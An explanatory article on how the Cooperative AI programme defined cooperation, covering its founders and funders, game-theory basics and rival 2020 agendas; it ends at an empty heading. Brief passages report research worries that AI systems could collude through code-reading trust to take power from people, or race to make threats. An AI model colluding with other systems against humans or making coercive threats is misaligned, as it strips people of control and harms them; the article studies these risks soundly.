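# How Cooperative AI research defined cooperation and cooperative intelligence

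## What is Cooperative AI, and which ideas does its definition rest on?

Cooperative AI is a research programme on how agents, whether people, organisations or machines, can find ways to improve their joint welfare, meaning how well off they are taken together. It covers situations ranging from two self-driving cars merging to governments failing to prepare for a pandemic even though all would gain from doing so. Eight researchers set the programme's agenda in 2020. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. The other seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including Kate Larson, who also worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

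In the founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) mainly asked other AI researchers to build machines with the skills to cooperate, build tools that help people cooperate (such as translation software or reputation systems), and share what they learned with the biologists and social scientists who already study cooperation. Much AI research had gone into making individual agents more intelligent, and Dafoe and colleagues thought it was time to work on groups as well. In one of their examples, driver A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Driver B would make room, but only if A commits to moving along and not staying in B's lane. Both gain if A can make that promise believable, and better cameras or steering would not help A do so.

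Dafoe and colleagues deliberately chose a name that points to a social goal, as "AI safety" and "fairness" do. A newcomer can learn what researchers study from labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory", but not why they study it. However, "cooperative" is a word of praise that can describe almost anything good. Dafoe and colleagues warned that without a technically precise scope, "Cooperative AI" could become "an amorphous cloud of meaning" that also included aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI.

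Researchers and funders also need a definition for practical reasons. A researcher who trains a pair of agents has to know whether they cooperate more than before, and a funder has to know which proposals belong to the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such work, describes its focus as "cooperative intelligence", the skills needed to promote cooperation, and acknowledges on the same page that researchers have not yet fully defined those skills.

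### How the programme began

- August 2019: Dafoe and colleagues write the first draft of the founding paper.
- June to September 2020: The organisers of a planned workshop circulate a statement of its aims from 4 June and publish it on 1 September.
- December 2020: The workshop takes place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the founding paper reaches the draft that researchers now cite, dated 15 December.
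- May 2021: A commentary in the journal *Nature* makes the case to a wider scientific public and announces the Cooperative AI Foundation, with 15 million dollars behind it.
- February 2025: The foundation publishes a report on multi-agent risks, which turns attention to the ways in which interacting AI systems can fail or do harm.

The group changed over time. NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI*, the page for the 2020 workshop, lists nine organisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Hadfield and Horvitz then wrote the *Nature* commentary with four of the founding paper's authors. The commentary's central claim is that research on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a by-product, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in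 Nature* (2021), a notice from Larson's own department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science. Much of the case for a separate programme depends on this prediction, because the new field would have less to do if ordinary progress in AI also produced good cooperators.

The 15 million dollars came from a Swiss nonprofit that the Cooperative AI Foundation first announced as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, an organisation concerned with the quality of life of future generations. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Polaris Ventures*, the nonprofit was founded in 2019 and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. A later EA Forum entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists cooperative AI among the funder's ways of reducing existential risks from conflict, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects.

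GovAI, Dafoe's own centre, says in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, its web summary of the paper, that the paper led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation. GovAI has an interest in making this claim, but the overlap of people makes it easy to believe. Four of the foundation's six listed trustees (Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Thore Graepel) co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, and a fifth, Jesse Clifton, works for the funder. The people who oversee grants for cooperative intelligence are largely the people who argued for the idea, so the definition they chose has had funding almost from the start.

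In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic body Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA in a new $10 million fund. According to the foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the fund is for research on the risks that arise when AI agents deployed by many different parties interact.

### The game theory behind it

The programme takes most of its basic vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. An agent is anything that chooses between actions and prefers some results to others, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is by an agent's own standard. If a woman cares about her brother's success, his success is part of her payoff, so agents who pursue their payoffs need not be selfish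 in the everyday sense. A game consists of the agents, the actions available to each, and the payoffs from every combination of actions.

Dafoe and colleagues take the fundamental preferences behind these payoffs as given. A neighbouring field, AI alignment, studies how to get a machine to have the preferences its user intends.

An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others', so no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If everyone in a country drives on the left, a lone driver gains nothing by moving to the right. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone in it.

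Economists often use the Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, to say that one result is better than another for a whole group. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. The test is attractive because any change that makes an agent worse off fails, so nobody has to decide whether one agent's gain is bigger than another's loss.

The prisoner's dilemma combines all of these ideas. The police hold two suspects, Row and Column, in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by testifying. The table lists Row's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

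| | Column stays silent | Column testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row testifies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 3 for silence and 5 for testifying. If Column testifies, Row gets 0 for silence and 1 for testifying. Row gets more by testifying in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. The same is true for Column, so both suspects testify and each gets 1. This is the game's only equilibrium. If both had stayed silent, each would have gotten 3.

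Neither suspect has made a mistake, and both can see the better result in the table. Talking it over in advance would not be enough, since a suspect who has promised silence still gets 5 for breaking the promise and 3 for keeping it if the other stays silent. Changing the situation might help. Dafoe and colleagues mention a conditional commitment, in which Row binds himself to stay silent if and only if Column does. Column then chooses between 3 (both silent) and 1 (both testify), and picks silence.

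Repeating the game can also make cooperation possible. Suppose the two prisoners expect to be arrested again, with a probability *w* that each round leads to another, and each stays silent until the other testifies, then testifies in every later round. Staying silent gives each prisoner 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Testifying now gives 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Silence is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2. Two agents who care only about their own payoffs can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting again is at least even, but they may also fail to, because testifying every time remains an equilibrium of the repeated game.

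Machines that learn have the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a review from outside the founding group, notes that without central coordination, groups of these agents have trouble discovering the strategies that would let them benefit from working together.

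The prisoner's dilemma is a game of mixed motives because both players prefer payoffs of 3, 3 to 1, 1 but disagree about 5, 0. Dafoe and colleagues put such games in the broad middle of a range. Games of pure common interest are at one end. In these, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', as in the card game Hanabi, where partners win or lose together. Games of pure conflicting interest, such as chess, are at the other end. Cooperation is impossible only in these games, because one agent's gain is always another's loss.

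By Dafoe and colleagues' count, pure conflict takes up very little of the range of possible games. If two players have two actions each, and all that matters is how each ranks the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, since two of the three will usually have something to gain by working together, "if only against the third player". This count covers possible games rather than real situations. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the world as well, but they present this only as a belief.

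AI researchers had nonetheless given conflicting interests a good deal of attention, and chess, Go and two-player poker are among their best-known successes. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and examined their citations to multi-agent work. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10 to 15 per cent of these citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by keyword is imprecise, but the gap is wide.

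### Three questions for any definition

A definition of cooperation has to specify whose welfare counts. When the two suspects, Row and Column, both stay silent, they improve their joint welfare, but the victims of their crime may be worse off. Their silence is a success if only the suspects' welfare counts, but it could be a failure when judged by social welfare, which includes everyone affected.

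A definition also has to specify what the result is compared with. Mutual silence is a Pareto improvement on mutual testimony, since both suspects go from 1 to 3. It is not a Pareto improvement on the case where Row testifies and Column stays silent, because Row would drop from 5 to 3. Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the test. A move from 1 each to 0 for Row and 5 for Column fails Pareto's test because Row loses. But if payoffs were like money, Column could give Row 2, leaving Row with 2 and Column with 3, and both would be better off than before. Economists call a change that passes this weaker test a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, even if Column never makes the transfer.

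Another question is whether cooperating agents must intend the result. Row and Column might both keep quiet because each distrusts the police, with no thought for the other, and they would still get 3 apiece. Researchers funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation approach this question differently. Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell treats a shared intention as a prerequisite for agents who cooperate towards a joint objective. At Bonn, Wolfram Barfuss studies how learning agents come to cooperate when the algorithm's designer did not set out to make them, which leaves open whether the agents themselves intend anything. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, at Michigan, focus their measures on outcomes, so an agent must be good at promoting the welfare of others as well as care about it.

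## Where did the definition come from?

Dafoe and colleagues drew largely on earlier work for their definition. Computer scientists had studied cooperation between programs for decades, and game theorists had terms for interests that only partly align. Economists had a way to describe a group as better off, and biologists had documented a very long history of cooperation among living things that cannot plan.

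### Kraus and the game theorists

The closest forerunner inside AI was Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments* (Kraus, 1997) began with automated agents that share an environment and therefore have to coordinate, such as two delivery robots that have to avoid blocking each other in a corridor. Kraus thought that cooperation went further than this and could improve either the performance of the individual agents or the behaviour of the system as a whole. Improving one can worsen the other, since a corridor rule that speeds up deliveries overall may slow one robot down.

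Kraus also wanted researchers to study agents with mixed motives, not only agents that share a goal. Dafoe and colleagues credit her with this argument and reuse several of the dimensions she used to organise the subject: how far the agents' interests agree, how many agents there are, whether they are people or machines, whether they can build institutions, and what resources they need to communicate and compute. For comparison, she looked outside computer science to other things that coordinate, including groups of people, animals and even particles.

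A year later, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, wrote that among agents pursuing their own goals, cooperation "cannot be taken for granted". For example, a robot would have to persuade a rival firm's robot to help it, but not a robot that shares its goal. Researchers were slow to study agents with different goals. Dafoe and colleagues note that a 2005 review of machine learning for cooperating agents, by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke, still dealt mostly with pure common interest.

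Game theorists had been working on mixed motives since the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are really bargaining problems, because even enemies usually want to avoid the worst results. A union and an employer disagree about wages, but both lose money in a long strike. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, sorted simple games by how the players' interests relate, and in 1966 he and Melvin Guyer published a catalogue of 78 of them. Dafoe and colleagues cite Schelling and Rapoport for the finding that how an interaction unfolds depends on how far the agents' payoffs agree. This is why their definition can include rivals, who may have something to gain together even if they dislike each other or want different things.

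### Economics and biology

Dafoe and colleagues write that economists often ask when people achieve "welfare-enhancing arrangements" and when they fail to. In this tradition, results matter more than motives, so a contract that leaves both firms richer is a success whatever they think of each other. The word "welfare" in "joint welfare" fits this approach.

Political scientists added an interest in why cooperation fails, especially in why states and factions fight wars that badly harm every side. They also study the rules under which groups make decisions. Dafoe and colleagues mention the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, which he describes as changing the game, is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

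Dafoe and colleagues summarise an account from biology in which the history of life is a series of steps, often called the major transitions, where smaller units combined into larger cooperative ones. Genes formed coalitions, and single cells formed bodies, which work only if each cell limits its own reproduction. Some ants, termites and primates formed societies with a division of labour. In 2005 the journal *Science* listed the evolution of cooperative behaviour among the top 25 questions facing science.

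A definition of cooperation that covers the cells in a body can't require cooperators to intend to help each other, because cells don't form intentions. Dafoe and colleagues similarly say that an agent "understands" another if its behaviour is adapted to what the other will do, even if that adaptation evolved and the agent does no reasoning. However, biologists usually measure benefit by reproduction, while economists usually measure it by preference, and genes have no preferences. The biological cases are therefore better read as an inspiration for the definition than as examples that satisfy it.

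### The reaction against zero-sum games

Dafoe and colleagues were also reacting against their own field's focus on two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and the video game StarCraft. These games are pure conflict, so nobody can learn to cooperate by playing them.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had good reasons for liking zero-sum games. A player in such a game can look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, however the opponent plays. If both players use such a strategy, they are in equilibrium, and a computer can find that equilibrium efficiently when the game is written out as a table of payoffs. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player has in mind. It does matter when drivers choose a side of the road, because left and right are both equilibria, but two drivers who pick different ones crash.

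The guarantee is much less useful when motives are mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, testifying guarantees each suspect a payoff of 1, but if both testify, they miss the 3 each they would have got by both staying silent. Researchers who have worked only on zero-sum games have not had to deal with this, or with the problems of trust and commitment that come with it.

Dafoe and colleagues used their citation count to check whether the habit was as widespread as the famous programs suggested. They sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", and found that papers on conflicting interests received a larger share of multi-agent citations in machine learning than in economics or other multi-agent research.

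This is decent evidence that the fields differ, but weaker evidence that machine learning neglected cooperation. A paper on image recognition might cite a Go program to show what neural networks can do, and that citation would count the same as one from a paper on strategy. Even in machine learning, at least 85 per cent of multi-agent citations went to work outside the conflicting-interest group. Economics may also be the wrong standard, since economists might pay too little attention to pure conflict.

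The other piece of evidence is the count of 144 two-player games, which comes from a catalogue by David Robinson and David Goforth. If no two results tie, Row can rank the four results of a game in 24 ways, and so can Column, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the labels on a player's two actions changes nothing important, so each game appears four times among the 576, and 144 distinct games remain. (Rapoport and Guyer had 78 because they also treated two games as one if they differed only in which player was Row.)

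Dafoe and colleagues don't give the exact number of pure-conflict games among the 144, but it can be calculated. In a game of pure conflict, Column's ranking is the reverse of Row's. Only one of Column's 24 possible rankings is that reverse, so 144 ÷ 24 = 6 games are pure conflict. Another 6 are pure common interest, because the two rankings are identical, and the other 132 are mixed.

The count gives every type of game the same weight, however often people play it, so it can't show that pure conflict is rare in life. It also covers only possible payoffs, so it can't reflect the fact that people create contests on purpose, such as elections, lawsuits and sport.

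The result also depends heavily on how strict the test for pure conflict is. Suppose Row ranks four outcomes A, B, C, D from best to worst, and Column ranks them D, C, A, B. They agree only that A is better than B. This is nearly pure conflict, but it counts as a mixed-motive game because the rankings aren't exact opposites. When each player has three actions, there are nine outcomes, and only one of the 362,880 possible rankings is the exact reverse of any given ranking, so pure conflict becomes very rare as games get bigger. The count shows that two agents will usually have something they could agree on. It doesn't show how much that is worth to them, because rankings leave out the size of gains and losses.

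Some of the zero-sum work was useful in other settings too. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for poker, later helped researchers improve results in mixed-motive games. By 2020 the field had also begun to change direction. Researchers were training agents on Hanabi and on Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen, and some were studying alliances and tax policy. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to speed up this shift and give it a common purpose.

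### Two other agendas from 2020

Two other research agendas from the same year also dealt with cooperation among AI systems, and both put more weight on catastrophe. Neither can have been a source for the founding paper's first draft, which dates from August 2019, but they show what else "cooperation" could have meant.

The earlier of the two, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), appeared in January. It set out a programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where Jesse Clifton worked. (Clifton is also the Cooperative AI Foundation trustee who works for its funder.) "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The paper defined cooperation failures rather than cooperation. It described them as potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between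 actors who have such AI, including destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas.

He gave a formal test for the last of these. The payoffs are *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* for cooperating with a defector. A symmetric two-player game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if players are tempted to defect by greed (*T* − *R* > 0), fear (*P* − *S* > 0) or both. The prisoner's dilemma with *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *S* = 0 meets these conditions, with a greed of 2 and a fear of 1.

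Clifton focused on conflict because fighting wastes what the parties could have shared, and more capable parties can waste more. He uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they both trusted a computer to simulate the war and gave the territory to the simulated winner, they could expect 60 and 40, which is 20 more for each than fighting.

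Clifton follows Fearon, who gave three explanations for why rational countries might fight. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or the prize may be impossible to divide. The simulated war deals with the problem of an indivisible prize, which leaves commitment and private information as the more plausible causes. Dafoe and colleagues want cooperative skills to overcome these two obstacles, among others, so the two programmes share much of their theory.

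Their concerns differ more. A conditional promise can help the two prisoners cooperate, but commitments can also cause disasters. Clifton's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver gains by being the first to throw his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. If both do this at once, they crash. Clifton feared that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might race to commit to threats in the same way.

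Some of Clifton's remedies would reduce the damage without making anyone cooperate. For example, an agent could adopt a "surrogate goal", something it doesn't truly value, so that anyone wishing to threaten it would threaten that instead. Clifton also says that a world with one dominant actor looks better at first sight, because there would be less conflict once that actor had won, though he doubts that the analysis is so simple. This reason for favoring a single winner would not arise in an agenda about joint gains.

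In June, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. Andrew Critch was at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at the Université de Montréal. The two groups knew of each other's work. Dafoe gave editorial feedback on ARCHES, and the founding paper cites it in a footnote as an agenda that partly emphasises cooperation.

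Critch and Krueger start from delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. Most safety research had considered one person delegating to one system. They expected this to change, because other people would want a share in any powerful system and other developers would copy it. Many people would then be delegating to many systems, with results that nobody planned. They compare such results to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose as competing firms' trading algorithms interacted.

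In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger often use "cooperative" to describe AI systems that serve a single goal. Dafoe and colleagues class this as pure common interest, a case at the edge of their subject. ARCHES also treats successful cooperation between machines as a possible danger. A war between AI systems might leave the Earth uninhabitable for people, but an unexpected coalition of AI systems might also take power away from them.

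One way to form such a coalition starts with programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program could stay silent if the other program's code is identical to its own, and testify otherwise. If both suspects submit this program, both stay silent and get 3. A suspect who submits a different program faces one that testifies and gets at most 1, so neither suspect has a reason to switch. People can't show anyone their source code, and Critch and Krueger worried that an economy built on this kind of trust might leave people out because they could not prove themselves trustworthy.

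### Why "Cooperative AI"?

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a name that showed the social purpose of the research, although a neutral one would have avoided a lot of trouble. They point out that researchers often name fields after something they hope to achieve, as with "artificial intelligence".

A neutral name such as "multi-agent AI" would also have covered the wrong things. It includes chess programs, which Dafoe and colleagues wanted to move away from, and doesn't obviously include translation software, which helps people cooperate but need not involve more than one machine. They saw a research field as a bet on which people should talk to each other, and they bet on AI researchers, economists, biologists and others who already had "cooperation" in common.

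"Cooperation" is a word of praise, so it makes whatever it describes sound good, yet firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating too. A Cooperative AI researcher who finds that two agents have become better at cooperating therefore has to explain why this might be bad. Critch and Krueger have less difficulty with "collaboration" in the oversight of AI, by which they mean only the exchange of reliable information and commitments. Because this definition doesn't require collaboration to be beneficial, they can say that it sometimes leads to collusion or groupthink.

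Dafoe and colleagues tried to limit the problem by fixing the term's scope. They say that improving joint welfare is a "relatively well defined and unambiguous" problem for any given situation and set of agents. But somebody still has to choose the set, and the two firms look cooperative only if their customers are left out.

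## What counts as cooperation under the 2020 definition?

Dafoe and colleagues describe their subject in three slightly different ways. The abstract of the founding paper describes an effort by agents who "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". The introduction describes a problem, in which agents could gain by working together "but are not easily able to do so". A later passage describes cooperative opportunities, situations where agents may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses.

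Suppose two farmers have neighbouring fields that flood, and a single ditch would drain both. If they want the ditch but can't agree on who should dig it, all three descriptions fit. If neither has thought of a ditch, they have an opportunity to cooperate but are making no effort, so the abstract's wording doesn't cover them. If they agree at once and dig it without difficulty, the introduction's wording doesn't cover them.

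Researchers who study efforts to cooperate, such as negotiations, will miss deals that nobody thought of. They can include those deals by studying opportunities, but they first have to work out what the agents could have achieved, which is harder to observe than what they tried. The wider wording, which covers opportunities, suits the founding paper better. In one of its examples, drivers would gain if their cars shared video of the road, with fair prices and privacy safeguards, whether or not any driver is looking for such a deal.

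The phrase "jointly improve their welfare", in the abstract, also differs in meaning from "improve their joint welfare", in the introduction. A deal that brings one farmer a large gain and the other a small loss may improve their joint welfare, even though one of them is worse off. The phrase "joint welfare" lasted, and Lewis Hammond still uses it to describe the field's aim in his recorded talk *Introduction to Cooperative AI*.

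Cecilia Tilli's *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* (2024) lists six descriptions of the field that she had collected before her job interview at the Cooperative AI Foundation. All six match wording in the founding paper, but they did not give her a concise answer to what cooperative AI is and is not. She concluded that people in the field had not yet agreed on a single definition.

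### Results matter, motives don't

All three versions define cooperation by its results, as economists do, and none requires the agent to make a sacrifice, though in everyday speech people often call someone cooperative for making one. If one agent gives up 5 so that another can gain 1, the act is generous, but it isn't a joint gain, because the first agent is worse off and the two together have lost 4.

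Many failures to cooperate have little to do with selfishness. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who blocks the cars behind him while he waits for a parked car to leave. He would happily let them pass, but one of them might take the space. If the other drivers could credibly promise not to take it, he would lose nothing by moving and they would get home sooner.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish between two perspectives for researchers. From the individual perspective, the researcher helps one agent achieve its own goals in a setting where cooperation is possible, for example by making a self-driving car better at signalling its next move. From the planner perspective, the researcher tries to make a whole population better off, usually by changing the rules or institutions that govern it. A planner might set a congestion charge, or design a navigation app that spreads drivers across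 routes without making anyone's journey worse than in ordinary traffic.

The planner's and the individual's perspectives can inform each other, since a planner has to know what individuals want, and a skilled individual can often see what would help the group. Dafoe and colleagues mention UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who argued that people working in international relations should "speak for the world". But the two aims can also differ. An agent can serve its own goals by getting a larger share of the same gains, which doesn't help a planner who wants to increase the total.

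### Taking preferences as given

Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and look for ways to cooperate in spite of them. One way to end the prisoner's dilemma is to change those preferences. If Row and Column each valued the other's payoff as much as his own, mutual silence would be worth 6 to each of them, mutual testimony 2, and any result where only one testifies 5. Each would then do better by staying silent whatever the other did, but this replaces the original game with an easier one.

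The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its online course, that companies have financial reasons to build AI agents that are not only friendly and altruistic but also strategic and hard to exploit. Customers may want such agents too. In another unit, *Cooperative Agents*, the foundation suggests that most people would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.

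The same unit covers methods for training agents to dislike unequal results, so researchers in the field sometimes change machines' preferences. This is compatible with the 2020 definition if the fixed preferences are those of the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the machines act. Suppose a program negotiates for each prisoner. Engineers could design both programs to value both prisoners' payoffs, but they would still measure success by the prisoners' own payoffs of 3 each. Dafoe and colleagues allow for this reading when they say the gains from better driving might go to the drivers or to the principals they drive for.

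Even when an agent's preferences are fixed, others may not know what they are. Jesse Clifton illustrated this with the ultimatum game, in an example Rohin Shah summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter*, his digest of safety research. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose a responder has always refused offers below $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers in future, or it may be committed to refusing unfair splits. Both explanations fit its past behaviour equally well, however many games anyone observes. But in a single game with no future, a responder that only cared about reputation would accept $1, while a committed one would refuse. If the proposer offers $1 because it wrongly assumes the responder only cares about reputation, both players get nothing.

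The agents can be people, machines or organisations. Dafoe and colleagues don't assume that these all cooperate in the same way. They note that self-driving cars that did well among other self-driving cars struggled with assertive human drivers, even when the humans only inched forward at a junction. Machines can also exchange far more information than people, and may find solutions, good or bad, that no human group would.

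The definition is hard to apply to organisations because they are made up of other agents. A merger might benefit two firms but leave many of their employees worse off. Whether it is a joint gain depends on whether the firms or the people in them count as the agents, and this has to be decided before the definition can be applied. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that cooperative opportunities can be nested in this way.

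### Coordination and pure conflict

The 2020 definition includes every case of pure common interest. For example, drivers choosing a side of the road have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat, but they can still crash if they guess differently. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The definition includes it because drivers who coordinate avoid a joint loss.

Dafoe and colleagues placed cases in which everyone shares a goal at the edge of their subject. They expected a lot of research on these cases and wanted work on mixed motives to complement it. The 2021 *Nature* commentary included both kinds. In Shah's summary, examples of cooperation between AI systems include Hanabi, in which the players share a goal, and Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances.

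Since then, the people who run the field have moved further towards mixed-motive settings, where interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. The Cooperative AI Foundation now tells students that the field is "primarily focused" on these settings because they make up most real interactions and produce particularly important and difficult problems. It also expects commercial incentives to drive much of the work on agents that share a goal. For example, a company that owns every robot in a warehouse will pay to stop them colliding. In September 2025, Tilli added a comment to her post saying that she would now put more emphasis on mixed-motive settings.

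The foundation applies a similar test to some of its grants. *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, its description of one funding area, requires a proposed system to directly address the mixed motives in a problem, which rules out most tools for summarising text or analysing data. The foundation also doesn't expect to fund work in this area on self-driving cars, the founding paper's main everyday example, unless they serve as a test case for more general conclusions. It may still accept the old definition, since a funder can leave out a cooperation problem because someone else will pay to solve it.

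The line between common interest and mixed motives isn't always clear either. According to the foundation's course, agents with almost identical goals can behave as if they had mixed motives when they have different information. For example, two managers might both want their company to succeed, but neither can check whether the other's sales forecast is honest.

The 2020 definition excludes only pure conflict, and a small change can make cooperation possible even there. Suppose two agents can only choose between 2 each and a result that gives the first 7 and the second 1. The first agent prefers the unequal result and the second prefers the equal one, so their interests are opposed. Now suppose the first agent can pay the second. If it takes the 7 and pays 2, it ends up with 5 and the second agent with 3, so both do better than with 2 each. Dafoe and colleagues mention both this effect of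 payments and its limit. In chess, one player's gain exactly matches the other's loss, so no payment could leave both better off.

### Is AI alignment part of the field?

Suppose Anna and Ben each have an AI assistant that answers their email, and Anna's keeps booking meetings at hours she hates. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem because there is a clear principal, Anna, whose preferences take priority over the assistant's. Even if both assistants do exactly what their owners want, they may fail to arrange a meeting because Anna insists on mornings and Ben on afternoons. This is a "horizontal" problem because it involves several principals whose preferences all count.

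Dafoe and colleagues treated horizontal problems as central to Cooperative AI and described the work of giving a machine the right preferences as "largely outside" the field. The person and the machine have a pure common interest if that work succeeds, and researchers turn to ways of controlling the machine if it fails. Control was not a main concern of the field either.

The distinction matters because solving every vertical problem would leave the horizontal ones. Tilli points out that two groups may each have an AI system that serves them faithfully, and the systems' rational choices may still lead to a poor result for both, as in an arms race. The foundation expects students who take the opening unit of its course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, to be able to explain why alignment may not be enough when there are many agents.

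By 2021, however, alignment had become more central. According to the *Alignment Newsletter*, the *Nature* commentary made cooperation between AI systems and humans one of the field's three main categories, alongside cooperation among machines and among people. Shah's central example of this category is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both do well only if the person gets what she wants, but the machine doesn't know at the start what that is and has to find out. The machine's task therefore involves both alignment and understanding a partner. The Cheriton School of Computer Science reported that the commentary's aims included AI that "aligns fairly" with human intentions, preferences and values.

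This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. The founding paper's abstract had already listed alignment among the areas the new research would integrate, and assistance games fit the 2020 definition as cases of pure common interest. Shah also thought better cooperation with humans would make a system easier to align with its principal.

Alignment soon became less central to cooperative AI. In her 2024 post, Tilli wrote that work on alignment is often relevant, but that aligning one system to one set of values is not cooperative AI. In 2025 she called one human paired with one AI a special case and less central. This narrower boundary is probably more useful, because someone has to decide how to weigh different people's preferences when a machine serves two people, but not when it serves one.

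### Is the problem well defined?

Dafoe and colleagues claim that improving joint welfare is a "relatively well defined and unambiguous" problem once the situation and the agents are fixed. A small example can test this claim. Two agents each have a welfare of 2, and they can move together to A, B or C.

| | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Product of gains | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
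| Now | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 8 | none: the second agent loses | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.5 |

If joint welfare is the sum of the payoffs, B is best, even though it harms the second agent. If only Pareto improvements count, B is excluded, and the product of the two agents' gains is highest at C. The worst-off agent does best at A. All three are reasonable measures of the pair's welfare, and the best move is different under each.

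The claim is partly right. Both A and C are better for both agents than staying put, so the pair clearly has a cooperative opportunity. But the first agent prefers C and the second prefers A. "Improve joint welfare" doesn't determine which they should choose, and requiring a Pareto improvement rules out only B.

If the payoffs were money and the agents could pay each other, they could agree on B. For example, the first agent could pay the second 1.75, leaving them with 5.25 and 2.75, and both would have more than at C. But any payment between 1 and 5 would leave both with more than they have now, so they would still have to agree on the amount.

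Some of these tests also depend on the units used for payoffs, which are arbitrary because each agent's payoffs follow its own standard. Suppose we multiply all the second agent's payoffs by ten, which doesn't change its preferences. It now has 20, and would get 30 at A, 10 at B and 25 at C. A now has the highest sum, at 33. The test based on the worst-off agent now favours B, where the lower payoff is 7, even though B is the only option that harms the second agent. Only the product of gains gives the same answer as before, since C still beats A, by 15 to 10.

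The product also has a weakness, because it depends on what the agents get if they fail to agree. Suppose the first agent in the original table would then get 0 instead of 2. The product of gains is now 3 × 1 = 3 at A and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 at C, so A becomes the best choice. The first agent gets a worse deal only because it would lose more without one. This would be reasonable in a theory of bargaining power, but much less obviously so in a definition of welfare.

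Economists call a rule for ranking results in this way a welfare function. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four of them, including versions of the three used above. The fourth, named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, divides the gains as nearly as possible in proportion to the most each agent could hope to gain. If B counts as a possible gain for the first agent, the target ratio is 5 to 1, and C comes closest with 6 to 1. If B doesn't count, because the second agent would never accept it, the target is 3 to 1, and A comes closest with 1 to 1. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B counts, even though the agents will never choose B. None of the four rules has all five properties that the paper compares.

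### When agents disagree about what is fair

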